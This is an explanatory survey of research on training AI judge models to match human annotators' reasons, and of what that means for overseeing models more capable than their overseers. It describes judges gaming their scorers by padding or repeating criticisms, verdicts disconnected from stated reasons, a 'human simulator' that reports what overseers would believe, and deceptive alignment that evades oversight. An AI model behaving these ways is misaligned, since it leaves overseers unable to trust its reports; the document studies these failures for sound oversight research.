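# Imitating human rationales and the oversight of models that outperform their overseers

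## What does it mean to supervise a model's reasoning with human rationales?

Companies train AI assistants partly on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The second model used to output a single number, but much recent research has moved to language models that write out their reasons and then give a verdict. These are called generative reward models, or judge models, and the assistant whose answers they score is called the policy model. A developer can train a judge model on reasons as well as verdicts, and annotators are the natural people to supply examples of good reasons. This makes sense while annotators can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it is much less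 clear what happens when the models know more than the annotators.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI's weak leadership. The annotator prefers A and writes that A is accurate, while B contains historical inaccuracies, such as its emphasis on the king's weakness. This note is a rationale, which means the stated reasons for a judgement, and it is also a critique because it points out a flaw in an answer. A judge model given the same two answers also picks A, but its stated reason is that both are factually correct and A is better structured.

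Under outcome supervision, the developer rewards the judge only for reaching the labelled verdict. The judge gets the full reward, and training strengthens whatever led it to that verdict, including its false belief that B is accurate. Under rationale supervision, the developer also compares the judge's reasons with a reference rationale (here the annotator's note) and gives the full reward only if they match well enough. This judge would receive a smaller reward.

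Notes like the annotator's come from datasets such as Nvidia's public HelpSteer3. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions produced the dataset's preference data. Three to five people rated how much better one answer in each pair was than the other and explained why in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but could not use language models. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, software work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. The reasons are therefore brief and contain what a fairly well qualified person with a search engine happened to notice.

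### Why a right verdict proves little

The judge's habits matter because another model learns from them. For each training prompt, the policy model writes several answers, the judge compares them, and a learning algorithm makes the winning answers more likely and the losing ones less likely. Nobody reads most of these comparisons. If the judge favors tidy structure, the policy model learns to write tidier answers, whether or not the history in them gets any better.

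Outcome supervision does little to stop this, because a verdict with two options is easy to guess. A judge that finds the real difference between the answers in a share *k* of the pairs and tosses a coin in the rest reaches the right verdict in *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of all pairs. If *k* is 0.4, the judge scores 70 per cent, but three in every seven of its correct verdicts are luck. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that the expected reward under outcome supervision equals the probability that the judge outputs the correct verdict, so two judges with the same probability earn the same reward, however different their reasons.

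Flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer much less often in mathematics than in choosing the better of two responses, because a bad derivation can produce so many wrong numbers. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked both kinds of task and found very few correct maths answers with invalid working. On pairs from HelpSteer3, flawed critiques accompanied 26 per cent of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 per cent of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models of early 2025.

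Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this failure "spurious correctness", meaning a right verdict supported by wrong or irrelevant reasons. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge rightly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list. Stronger models do this less often. On HelpSteer3, 46 per cent of correct verdicts from the small open model Qwen3-8B were spurious in this way, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-5 in its thinking mode.

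Such percentages depend on the reference rationale. Sun and colleagues point out that a judge's reasons may differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on unsupported claims. Some reasons counted as spurious could be sound ones that no annotator thought of. A few such cases are harmless, but the worry about oversight starts with them.

The term "deceptive alignment" has more than one meaning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use it for right verdicts with wrong reasons. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, use a similar phrase for any case in which a model's reasoning and its final answer give contradictory signals about safety. Neither usage requires the model to pretend anything, but the older meaning does. The glossary of *Risks from Learned Optimization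 in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) applies the term to a model that knows enough about its training objective to seem a better fit for it than it is. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a system that appears benign under evaluation and evades oversight to pursue its own objectives. A judge that favors bulleted lists need not have a hidden objective, and spurious correctness alone is not evidence of one.

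### Three uses of a human rationale

A developer can use an annotator's rationale in quite different ways, and the annotator's limits take effect at a different point in each.

The most direct way to supervise a model's reasoning with human rationales is to fine-tune it to write rationales of the same kind. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI did this with human critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A model that learns to reproduce such critiques also learns the annotators' sense of what matters. It can learn their oversights too, since nothing in the training text marks what they missed.

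Rewarding likeness gives the judge more freedom. It writes its own reasons without seeing the annotator's, and another model then checks how far the two agree. Wang, Wang and colleagues, Lai and colleagues, and Wang, Liu and colleagues all train judges this way, with different scoring rules, and take human reasons from HelpSteer3. Where a dataset held only verdicts, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference rationale. Wang, Liu and colleagues also measure rationale consistency, the average share of the human's reasons that the judge also gives. The judge can arrive at the annotator's points in any way, but it earns nothing for a good point that the annotator left out.

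The developer can also show the rationale to the judge as an aid. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which of 49 model-written critiques were sound. It was right 73 per cent of the time unaided, and 92 per cent of the time when it compared each critique with the core points of a human one. The smaller GPT-5-mini improved from 49 to 86 per cent. These gains are large, but the sample is tiny. Models can also write critiques to help human judges. Saunders and colleagues' human labellers found about 50 per cent more flaws when they had critiques from the OpenAI model. A judge who is shown a rationale can check it against the answer and reject it, whereas a model being trained to match that rationale cannot, or at least is not rewarded for doing so.

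In practice the uses overlap, because the checking model in a likeness-based method is itself given the human rationale as help, and its conclusion becomes the judge's reward.

### When the overseer knows less than the model

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two definitions of it. The first, from 2016, is the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. The second, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues adopted in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. A judge model clearly helps when human time is scarce, because it can repeat an annotator's kind of judgement as often as a developer wants, but it is harder to say whether it helps when people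 lack the ability to judge the work.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. A smaller version of this problem is already common. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies "vibe coding", in which a person without much software training describes a program in plain language and a model builds it. The user can't fully specify the program or verify the result.

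There are many proposals for dealing with this, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Most plans include better graders. According to Patel's (2026) summary in the interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

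Whether a model outperforms its overseer depends on the person and the task. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues wanted participants who knew less than the model, and gave each of two tasks to five people. In each group one person beat the model, and the researchers left that person out of the results. On specialised exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84 per cent unaided, against 57 per cent for the other four. On questions about long stories under a five-minute limit, the scores were 89 and 49 per cent. A single pool of annotators may likewise contain people who can oversee a model on tax law and people who cannot, and an average over the pool hides the difference.

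### Three claims inside the annotator ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the pessimistic case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that when a human expert decides in advance whether an action is good, the agent usually hits an "impenetrable ceiling" because it cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They apply the same argument to reasoning: an agent that learned from human thoughts 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. Burns and colleagues have the opposite intuition, that a strong model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text, so a supervisor may only need to draw out what is there. For example, a model that can write complicated code should have some idea whether the code follows the instructions.

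The annotator ceiling is the hypothesis that a model supervised by matching annotators cannot judge better than they do. It combines three claims that need separate tests. The French Revolution case shows how one can be true without the others. Suppose that answer A, the better one, had also contained a wrong date that the annotator missed.

One claim is that, over many pairs, the judge will be right no more often than its annotators. If the date error is serious enough to make B the better answer, a judge limited in this way will still choose A. Testing the claim requires a more reliable source of truth than the annotators, such as specialists or, in mathematics, a computer-checked proof.

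The judge may also detect a problem, such as the wrong date, and leave it out of its rationale, since a reason missing from the reference earns no reward and under some scoring rules slightly lowers the score. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed the theory behind this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, and a "reporter" that learns to answer questions about the vault from cases that people understand. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" puts the system's knowledge into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the camera footage, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever a person would be fooled. If the human answers contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes as well. This argument is based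 on a toy model and describes what could happen. Measurements of real systems by Saunders and colleagues point the same way, suggesting that even large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. Such omissions are a serious problem for oversight even if the judge's verdicts are excellent, because a person who reads the rationale learns only the reasons it includes.

The third claim is about what the policy model learns. If no reward depends on the date, training does not push the policy to get dates right. The judge's accuracy is not enough to predict what the policy will learn, because an experiment by Lai and colleagues found that judges with nearly equal accuracy can lead to very different policies. They took two judges that scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks and used each to train the same small policy model. Reward climbed steadily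 under both. Under one judge the policy kept improving on outside tests, and under the other its performance collapsed. The judge behind the collapse had the higher rate of spurious correctness, 59 per cent against 40 on HelpSteer3. However, two judges are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse, since the models differed in other ways.

All three claims are much weaker for questions of taste, because the annotator's judgement may itself be the standard of correctness. Silver and Sutton themselves count a person's report that a cake was tasty as a proper signal from the world, and rank it above an expert's opinion of the recipe. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that some formal work on oversight goes further and defines a correct answer by human judgement.

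However, few requests are purely matters of taste. In one comparison that Wang, Liu and colleagues describe, a user wanted powerful ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The expert preferred answer B for mostly factual reasons: A never named the product and ran over 100 characters. The judge model o3-mini also chose B, partly for its emoji and partly for its claim, which the model did not check, that the ads were under 100 characters. Readers decide whether an ad is powerful, but an annotator, like a model, can be wrong about its character count.

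## How are judge models trained to give human reasons, and does it improve them?

One way to train a judge model on human reasons is to fine-tune it directly on annotators' notes, which avoids having to turn the free text of the notes and the judge's rationales into a number for the training algorithm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried this with 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3. Averaged over seven tests of judging, the score of the small open model Qwen3-4B fell from 62.9 to 61.4, while that of the larger Gemma3-12B rose from 63.1 to 65.2. Outcome supervision produced higher scores for both models, 65.9 and 67.4, but it used five times as many training pairs.

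Other researchers let the judge write its own reasons and reward it when those reasons agree with a reference. Two teams at Alibaba and one at StepFun published versions of this idea in January and February 2026. They disagree about how to score agreement and how much to reward a correct verdict when the reasons don't agree with the reference.

### Counting the reasons a judge shares with people

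Wang, Liu and colleagues, most of them in Alibaba's Qwen team, call their scoring procedure MetaJudge. It starts from the HelpSteer3 comments, in which several people may repeat or contradict one another about the same pair of answers. GPT-5 rewrites these comments as a checklist of separate, specific criticisms, dropping vague remarks, duplicates and conflicting points. The researchers instruct it not to add any evaluation of its own. They read 93 of the checklists and found them faithful to the originals. For their benchmark they kept 1,000 pairs with three to seven reasons each, about 4.4 on average.

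The filter can throw away useful remarks. In one conversation, a user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. An annotator noted that the man's first name was Douglas. GPT-5 dropped the remark as extraneous because it criticised neither answer, although it helps explain where the user went wrong.

For each human reason on the checklist, a second language model then finds the closest reason on the judge's own list and scores how fully it makes the same point, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A complaint that an answer is illogical scores 0 if it doesn't locate the fault. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, since otherwise a single broad complaint could cover the whole checklist. The procedure uses whichever allowed set of pairings has the highest total score.

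Rationale consistency is that total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all the pairs. If *S* is the best total for a pair, *H* is the number of human reasons and *N* is the number of pairs, then

*RC* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*S*/*H*)

Extra reasons don't lower the score, so the researchers limited each model to a fixed number of reasons in testing, such as five, to stop it from listing everything.

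In the comparison of ads for the game Tips, the expert's checklist had four items. Three were criticisms of answer A, which left out the game's name, used hashtags (unsuitable for ads), and exceeded the 100-character limit. The fourth was a criticism of the winner, answer B, which left out the idea of playing in advance. The model o3-mini commented on emoji and layout, matched none of the four items, and scored 0. The larger model o3 matched all but the hashtag item and scored 0.75. Both models chose B, so outcome supervision would have rewarded them equally.

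Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower than o3's, though their accuracy was similar. The best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that there is a lot of room for improvement, but a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two annotators' reasons would match.

The measure seems fairly stable across matching models and groups of annotators. When the researchers replaced the matching model, Qwen3 Plus, with the stronger DeepSeek-R1, the scores hardly changed (*R*² = 0.983). The ranking of models also stayed much the same on 207 creative-writing pairs from a different group of annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85. However, these checks cannot rule out that the two matching models agree with each other but match reasons differently from the way a person would.

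### From a score to a reward

For training, the Qwen team replaced the simple share with average precision, a measure from search engine research that takes order into account. The judge has to list its reasons from most to least important. For each reason that matches a human one, the scorer calculates what fraction of the reasons up to that point in the list have matched. It then adds up these fractions and divides by the number of human reasons.

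Suppose the human gave four reasons, and the judge gives five, of which three match. If the matching reasons come first, the score is (1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75. If they come last, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. A reason that is not on the checklist lowers the score only when it appears above one that is. The judge therefore learns to list first the reasons that annotators are likely to mention.

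The researchers multiply this score by the verdict reward, which is 1 for the labelled verdict and 0 otherwise. A right verdict with no matching reasons therefore gets a total reward of 0, the same as a wrong verdict. o3-mini's judgement of the ads would also have received 0.

They also tried removing the verdict reward and rewarding the judge only for its reasons, but this failed. The judge began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its stated reasons, because nothing in the reward depended on the verdict. This suggests that teaching a judge to reason like a person won't by itself make it decide well, since a model can evidently learn to write the expected reasons without using them to reach its verdict. Multiplying the two rewards makes the judge produce good reasons and a good verdict together, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from the reasons.

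The graded score also lets the judge learn from more pairs. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the judge writes several judgements of the same pair, eight in this case. The algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Under outcome supervision, if all eight verdicts are right, they all score the same and the judge learns nothing from the pair. This happens often. A judge with a 90 per cent chance of being right on a pair will be right all eight times in 43 per cent of attempts. If the reward also depends on the reasons, the eight scores usually differ, so the judge can still learn from the pair. Some of the benefit of rationale supervision could come simply from these extra distinctions.

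The judge is prompted to predict which answer will be "more favored by human expert annotators", not which answer is better. It is therefore trained to forecast people's opinions, much as the "human simulator" does in the example of the diamond and the vault.

The new reward produced better judges than outcome supervision did when everything else was held constant. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding comparisons, the team's 30-billion-parameter judge improved from 75.7 to 82.0 per cent and its 14-billion-parameter judge from 70.0 to 79.1. The gains were smaller on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and resists attractive style. There the larger judge improved from 84.9 to 87.1 and the smaller from 83.6 to 86.7. Gains also varied by subject, with the larger judge improving from 76.2 to 95.2 on JudgeBench's coding pairs but not improving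 on its maths pairs.

The team then used each of the two 30B judges to train a policy model and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding requests. In creative writing, the policy scored 41.1 before training, 62.0 after training with the outcome-supervised judge, and 69.1 after training with the rationale-supervised one. On the benchmark's other hard prompts, the scores were 19.1 and 21.2 with overlapping confidence intervals, so the rationale-supervised judge had a clear advantage only in creative writing. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that writing requests often contain word limits and required elements, and that training on verdicts alone does little to reward a judge for checking them, an explanation that fits the Tips example.

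Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.25 to 0.21 under outcome supervision, as the judge's remarks became vaguer, and rose to 0.37 under the combined reward. The creative-writing pairs are a better test because the judge had not trained on that kind of annotation. On those pairs, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.17 under outcome supervision and ended at 0.25 under the combined reward. So the judge trained with the combined reward mostly kept its existing overlap with human reasons outside its training data.

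### A bonus for the main point

Another Alibaba team, Wang, Wang and colleagues, had published a more lenient scheme a month earlier, called RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback). The judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict whatever its reasons, plus a bonus if its critique is close enough to the human one.

To measure closeness, GPT-5-mini picks out the core arguments in both critiques, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. It then calculates an F1 score, which balances the share of the judge's arguments that match the human's against the share of the human's arguments that the judge covers. If the judge makes *j* core arguments, the human makes *h*, and *m* of them match, the score is 2*m*/(*j* + *h*). The judge gets the bonus when the score is above 0.5.

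When the human critique names a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, the scorer ignores the rest of the critique, so *h* is 1. A judge that names the same error and one other core argument scores 2/3 and gets the bonus. If it names the error and two other arguments, however sound, it scores exactly 0.5 and gets no bonus. In these cases the rule favors judges that say little beyond what the human said.

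The team switched to F1 after first rewarding only the share of human arguments the judge covered. Under that reward, the judge learned to list a huge number of criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. F1 removed that incentive, but in long training runs the judge learned to repeat the same criticism. The team then instructed the scorer to check for repetition first and give zero if it found any. They also withheld the bonus whenever the verdict was wrong, and found that performance dropped without this rule.

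Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set came with human critiques. In the team's experiments, giving the bonus on those pairs and using outcome supervision on the rest did worse than using outcome supervision on all pairs. The team instead used an auxiliary model called MetaRM, a copy of the judge with a final layer that outputs a single number. MetaRM takes the question, the two answers and the judge's critique, and predicts the bonus that the critique would have received if a human critique had been available. It learns this from the HelpSteer3 pairs and continues training alongside the judge, because a frozen version becomes less accurate as the judge's critiques change. On a pair without a human critique, the reward for a correct verdict is 1 plus MetaRM's predicted bonus.

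MetaRM has no human critiques for those other pairs, so it relies on the differences it learned between matching and non-matching critiques on HelpSteer3. In effect, it applies the annotators' standards to maths problems, safety questions and social media posts that the annotators never discussed. This is useful when the standards carry over, but Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that they may not hold across regions and cultures.

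To test the bonus, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with and without it. They report average accuracies over seven benchmarks of 0.648 with the bonus and 0.616 without it. The first average appears to be an error, since the seven scores listed for that judge average 0.634. The bonus helped on every benchmark, but the average gain was about two percentage points, not three.

The results for policy models were more impressive. The team trained one policy with the RM-NLHF judge and another with an outcome-supervised judge, then had four strong models compare the two policies' answers on Arena Hard. On average, the RM-NLHF policy won 52.3 per cent of the comparisons and lost 39.4 per cent. Its margin was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the evaluator, but only between 5 and 6 points with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers, so a bias towards longer answers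 does not explain the preference for it.

This training depends on GPT-5-mini's ability to recognise a good critique by comparing it with the human one. Its 86 per cent success rate in the test described earlier is based on only 49 critiques, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 93 per cent. The figure may also be too high, because the researchers chose this combination of model and scoring rule from 21 that they compared on the same 49 critiques. Random scoring mistakes would only slow down learning. The excessive lists and repeated criticisms are more worrying, because they show a judge learning to exploit its scorer's systematic mistakes.

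### References written by a model

In R-Align, a method from Lai and colleagues at StepFun, the judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and a checking model finds that its rationale identifies the decisive reasons in the reference, and 0 otherwise. The StepFun team calls the checking model MetaRM, the same name RM-NLHF uses, but theirs always has a reference, unlike RM-NLHF's.

The treatment of a lucky guess is the main practical difference between these rewards.

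| Method | Wrong verdict | Right verdict, no matching reasons | Right verdict, matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RM-NLHF | 0 | 1 | 1 plus a bonus |
| Qwen team's method | 0 | 0 | up to 1, depending on number and order |
| R-Align | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote all of R-Align's reference rationales, so they are less human than the method's description might suggest. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' comments into a single judgement. The researchers told it to accept as fact any error the annotators had identified, and not to overrule them from its own knowledge unless their comments blatantly violated the user's request. The other datasets had no comments, so the researchers told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why that answer was better. If it found no important difference, they told it to justify the label by minor factors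 such as tone, brevity or formatting. Some references may therefore contain the kind of reason R-Align is meant to discourage.

These machine-written explanations made up most of the training material. Sun and colleagues list 109,000 training pairs for R-Align, and roughly a third came from HelpSteer3, the only part with human reasons.

R-Align changed the judges' reasons much more than their verdicts. On HelpSteer3, the 14-billion-parameter judge was 75.5 per cent accurate after outcome supervision and 76.3 per cent accurate after R-Align. Its rate of spurious correctness was 40.0 per cent before training, 46.9 per cent after outcome supervision and 29.2 per cent after R-Align, so outcome supervision made its reasons worse and R-Align made them better. R-Align also improved the reasons of the 8-billion-parameter judge, which outcome supervision had not made worse.

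Policies trained with these judges also improved. The starting policy averaged 53.9 over eight benchmarks. Training with the outcome-supervised 8B judge raised this to 57.6, and training with the R-Align judge raised it to 59.7. With the 14B judges, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7, respectively. An 8B judge with no special training produced a policy that scored 58.1, so outcome supervision had made that judge slightly less useful for training policies. But training with the R-Align 8B judge lowered the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 32.0 to 26.9, while training with the untrained 8B judge raised it to 35.0.

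Lai and colleagues also tested whether label accuracy or fidelity better predicts how well a judge's policy performs. Fidelity is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. On HelpSteer3, fidelity had a correlation of 0.947 with the policies' average performance, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy. This is the most striking result in favor of supervising reasons, but it comes from only a few judges.

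The difference also seems to depend heavily on one judge, RRM-32B, which is the one behind the policy collapse described earlier. Among the other six, which appear in the main table of policy results, the correlation is about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for label accuracy, a much smaller difference. RRM-32B's failure is worth knowing about, but one case can't establish a general rule. Two of the other six judges were R-Align's own, and any benefit of that training would strengthen the correlation with fidelity, whether or not it came from better reasons.

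### A rerun by another team

So far, each method's inventors have reported favorable results for it. In October 2026, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent tested two of the methods against outcome supervision when they presented their own, EnGRICH. They used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The Qwen team's method needs a human rationale for every pair, so it could use only those 12,000. The policy column below gives creative-writing scores on Arena Hard v2 for a small policy model trained with each version of the 12B judge. The policy model scored 15.2 before training.

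| Training of the judge | 4B judge, average of seven tests | 12B judge, average of seven tests | Policy, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 65.9 | 67.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen team's method | 65.9 | 66.6 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 21.4 |

In the rerun, the earlier methods have almost no advantage over outcome supervision. RM-NLHF is slightly ahead of it with one judge and slightly behind with the other. The Qwen team's method matches it with the smaller judge, despite using a fifth of the data, and falls behind with the larger one. The rerun may understate both methods, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Its judges were also smaller than the Qwen team's, and training updated only a small set of added weights. Even so, the results suggest that the benefit of matching human reasons depends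 heavily on the model, the data and the training details.

Sun and colleagues obtained a similar result when they tested R-Align's published 8B judge. It scored 72.8 on RM-Bench and 48.6 on JudgeBench, where they counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders. They also trained an outcome-supervised judge from a model of the same size and family, starting from about 12,000 pairs, and it scored 73.5 and 48.3. The two judges differed in their data and training algorithm, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, R-Align's judge showed no visible advantage despite having nine times as many pairs and a reward for good reasons.

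EnGRICH did do better, perhaps partly because of its design. A "rubric" model lists the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It first learns to do this from lists that a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, derived from the human critiques. A verifier then marks each point as covered, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. With *m* points covered, *u* missing and *e* misstated, the score is 2*m*/(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*), so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. If every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the judge receives the rubric and the marks for one attempt and tries again.

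The rubric model also keeps training alongside the judge. On pairs with human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its rubric ranks the judge's attempts in the same order as the human-derived rubric would. On the rest, it gets a higher reward for ranking attempts with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. When the rubric model was frozen after its initial training on human critiques, the 12B judge's seven scores averaged 66.7, slightly below outcome supervision. The standards learned from people helped only after the rubric model had adjusted them, and much of that adjustment relied on verdicts alone.

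### Human reasons or simply more feedback?

A judge trained to match human reasons receives more information than one trained on verdicts, but machine-written reasons could in principle supply as much. None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of using human-written reasons. Doing so would require training the same judge on the same pairs with the same scoring rule, once with human-written references and once with machine-written ones.

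R-Align improved judges and policies with references that were mostly Gemini's own explanations of a label, which comes close to showing that human reasons are unnecessary. But its HelpSteer3 references drew on human comments, and Lai and colleagues do not measure the effect of those pairs separately.

Better evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who used no reference rationales. They had models check whether a judge's claims were sound, covered the important issues, and supported the verdict. Their Qwen3-8B judge beat its outcome-supervised counterpart by 76.2 to 73.5 on RM-Bench and by 52.0 to 48.3 on JudgeBench. It also moved closer to human reasons without training on any, as its average precision against the human checklists in the Qwen team's benchmark rose from 0.206 to 0.262. A judge can therefore come to share more of people's reasons by getting better at finding sound ones.

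There is some evidence on the other side. When Li and colleagues kept the 60,000 pairs and their labels fixed and increased the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, the judges' accuracy and the quality of their critiques both improved. This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of human critiques, but each critique reached the rubric model through Qwen3.7-Max, so adding human critiques also added work by a much stronger model. The test on 49 critiques is cleaner but very small. The human notes helped GPT-5-mini so much that they evidently contained something it had not found on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less from them, and an even better checker might gain less still.

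How much these results bear on the annotator ceiling depends on where the verdict labels come from. In HelpSteer3 they come from the annotators, so a judge that scores well there has learned to agree with them. JudgeBench and RM-Bench are more informative because their labels rest on verifiable answers, so the Qwen team's gains on them can't come from just matching the annotators' taste. But those gains don't show that the judge surpassed its annotators, because we don't know how the annotators would have scored on the same pairs.

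None of the rewards was designed for pairs where the annotators preferred the worse answer. On such a pair, a judge that chooses the better answer receives zero under every method in the first table, including outcome supervision, however good its reasoning.

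## When would matching human reasons hold a better judge back?

The argument for an annotator ceiling starts from the fact that people supply the verdict labels and many of the reference reasons. Where they make a mistake, the judge gets the highest reward for repeating it, and training reinforces whatever gets the highest reward. According to this argument, with enough training the judge will make its annotators' mistakes even if it initially judged those cases correctly.

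Matching human reasons would hold a better judge back only if training penalizes the judge for noticing more than the annotators did and overrides what it already knows. The annotators' mistakes would also have to follow a pattern, because a judge can't learn to reproduce mistakes it can't predict.

### What a judge earns for noticing more

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A and gives four reasons. The judge also prefers A and lists all four, but it adds a serious flaw in B that no annotator saw. Under average precision, the score the Qwen team uses, the judge's reward is 1.00 if it lists that flaw last, but only (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5)/4, or about 0.68, if it lists the flaw first. A judge that lists its most important reasons first, as the prompt requires, will put a decisive flaw at the top and lose about a third of its reward.

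RM-NLHF, which counts core arguments and ignores their order, is less strict. The judge makes five arguments, four of which match the human's four, so the F1 score is 8/9, or 0.89. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the judge gets the full bonus. It could add seven more unmatched arguments and still get the full bonus, but it would lose the bonus with an eighth. If the human had given fewer arguments, the judge could add fewer.

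R-Align checks only whether the judge named the decisive reasons in the reference, so naming an extra flaw should not count against the judge. However, Lai and colleagues also instruct the checking model to reject a rationale that invents problems. If a flaw is real but too obscure for the checker to confirm, the checker may treat it as invented.

| What the judge does | Average precision | RM-NLHF | R-Align |
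|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the four human reasons | 1.00 | 1 plus bonus | 1 |
| Adds the new flaw at the end | 1.00 | 1 plus bonus | 1, if the checker accepts the flaw |
| Puts the new flaw first | 0.68 | 1 plus bonus | 1, if the checker accepts the flaw |
| Gives three human reasons and misses the flaw | 0.75 | 1 plus bonus | 1, if the three include the decisive ones |
| Finds a flaw in A that makes B better, and chooses B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

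Under average precision, a judge that misses both the flaw and one of the human reasons scores 0.75, while a judge that finds everything and ranks it sensibly scores 0.68. The training algorithm enlarges this small gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues standardise the scores within each group of eight attempts by dividing each attempt's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If seven attempts score 0.75 and one scores 0.68, the lower-scoring attempt gets an adjusted score of about −2.6, the same as if the others had scored 1 and it had scored 0.

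Wang, Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a user asked for a list of moves for Valencia Inferno, a fighting game character. The human checklist listed three faults in the worse answer: it misnamed the setting, formatted its lists inconsistently and left out a section on unique abilities. A judge trained with the combined reward found all three, along with two typos that the checklist did not include, "novelists" for "movelist" and "Valcia" for "Valencia". Because the typos were second and fourth on the judge's list, its average precision would be about 0.76 instead of 1.00. Little would be lost if a judge stopped mentioning typos, but the score would drop in the same way if it reported a security hole in code that the checklist had missed.

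The case in the last row of the table is more serious, but outcome supervision doesn't reward the judge there either. That limit comes from the labels, and matching human reasons doesn't create or remove it. A judge can therefore usually give extra reasons if it puts them last, but the labels strictly limit its verdicts.

Even the hard limit does not affect every mislabelled pair. If the annotator chose the worse answer and all eight attempts choose the better one, they all score zero, and the scores give no basis for making one attempt more likely than another. A judge that chooses the better answer 95 per cent of the time will do so in all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. In the remaining cases, at least one attempt agrees with the annotator, and training can make that attempt more likely. Wang, Liu and colleagues went through their data only twice, so a single mislabelled pair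 cannot teach the judge much, but a mistake that recurs across thousands of pairs can.

### Mistakes that cancel out and mistakes that don't

Because a judge learns from many annotators, it can become better than any one of them. If three annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five such annotators, the figure is 94.2 per cent. But if they all make mistakes on the same pairs, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, however many people vote.

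Most groups of people presumably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose a shared blind spot makes everyone wrong on 10 per cent of pairs, and on the rest each person has an independent eight in nine chance of being right. Each annotator is still right 80 per cent of the time. A majority of three is right 86.9 per cent of the time, and adding more annotators can't raise that above 90 per cent.

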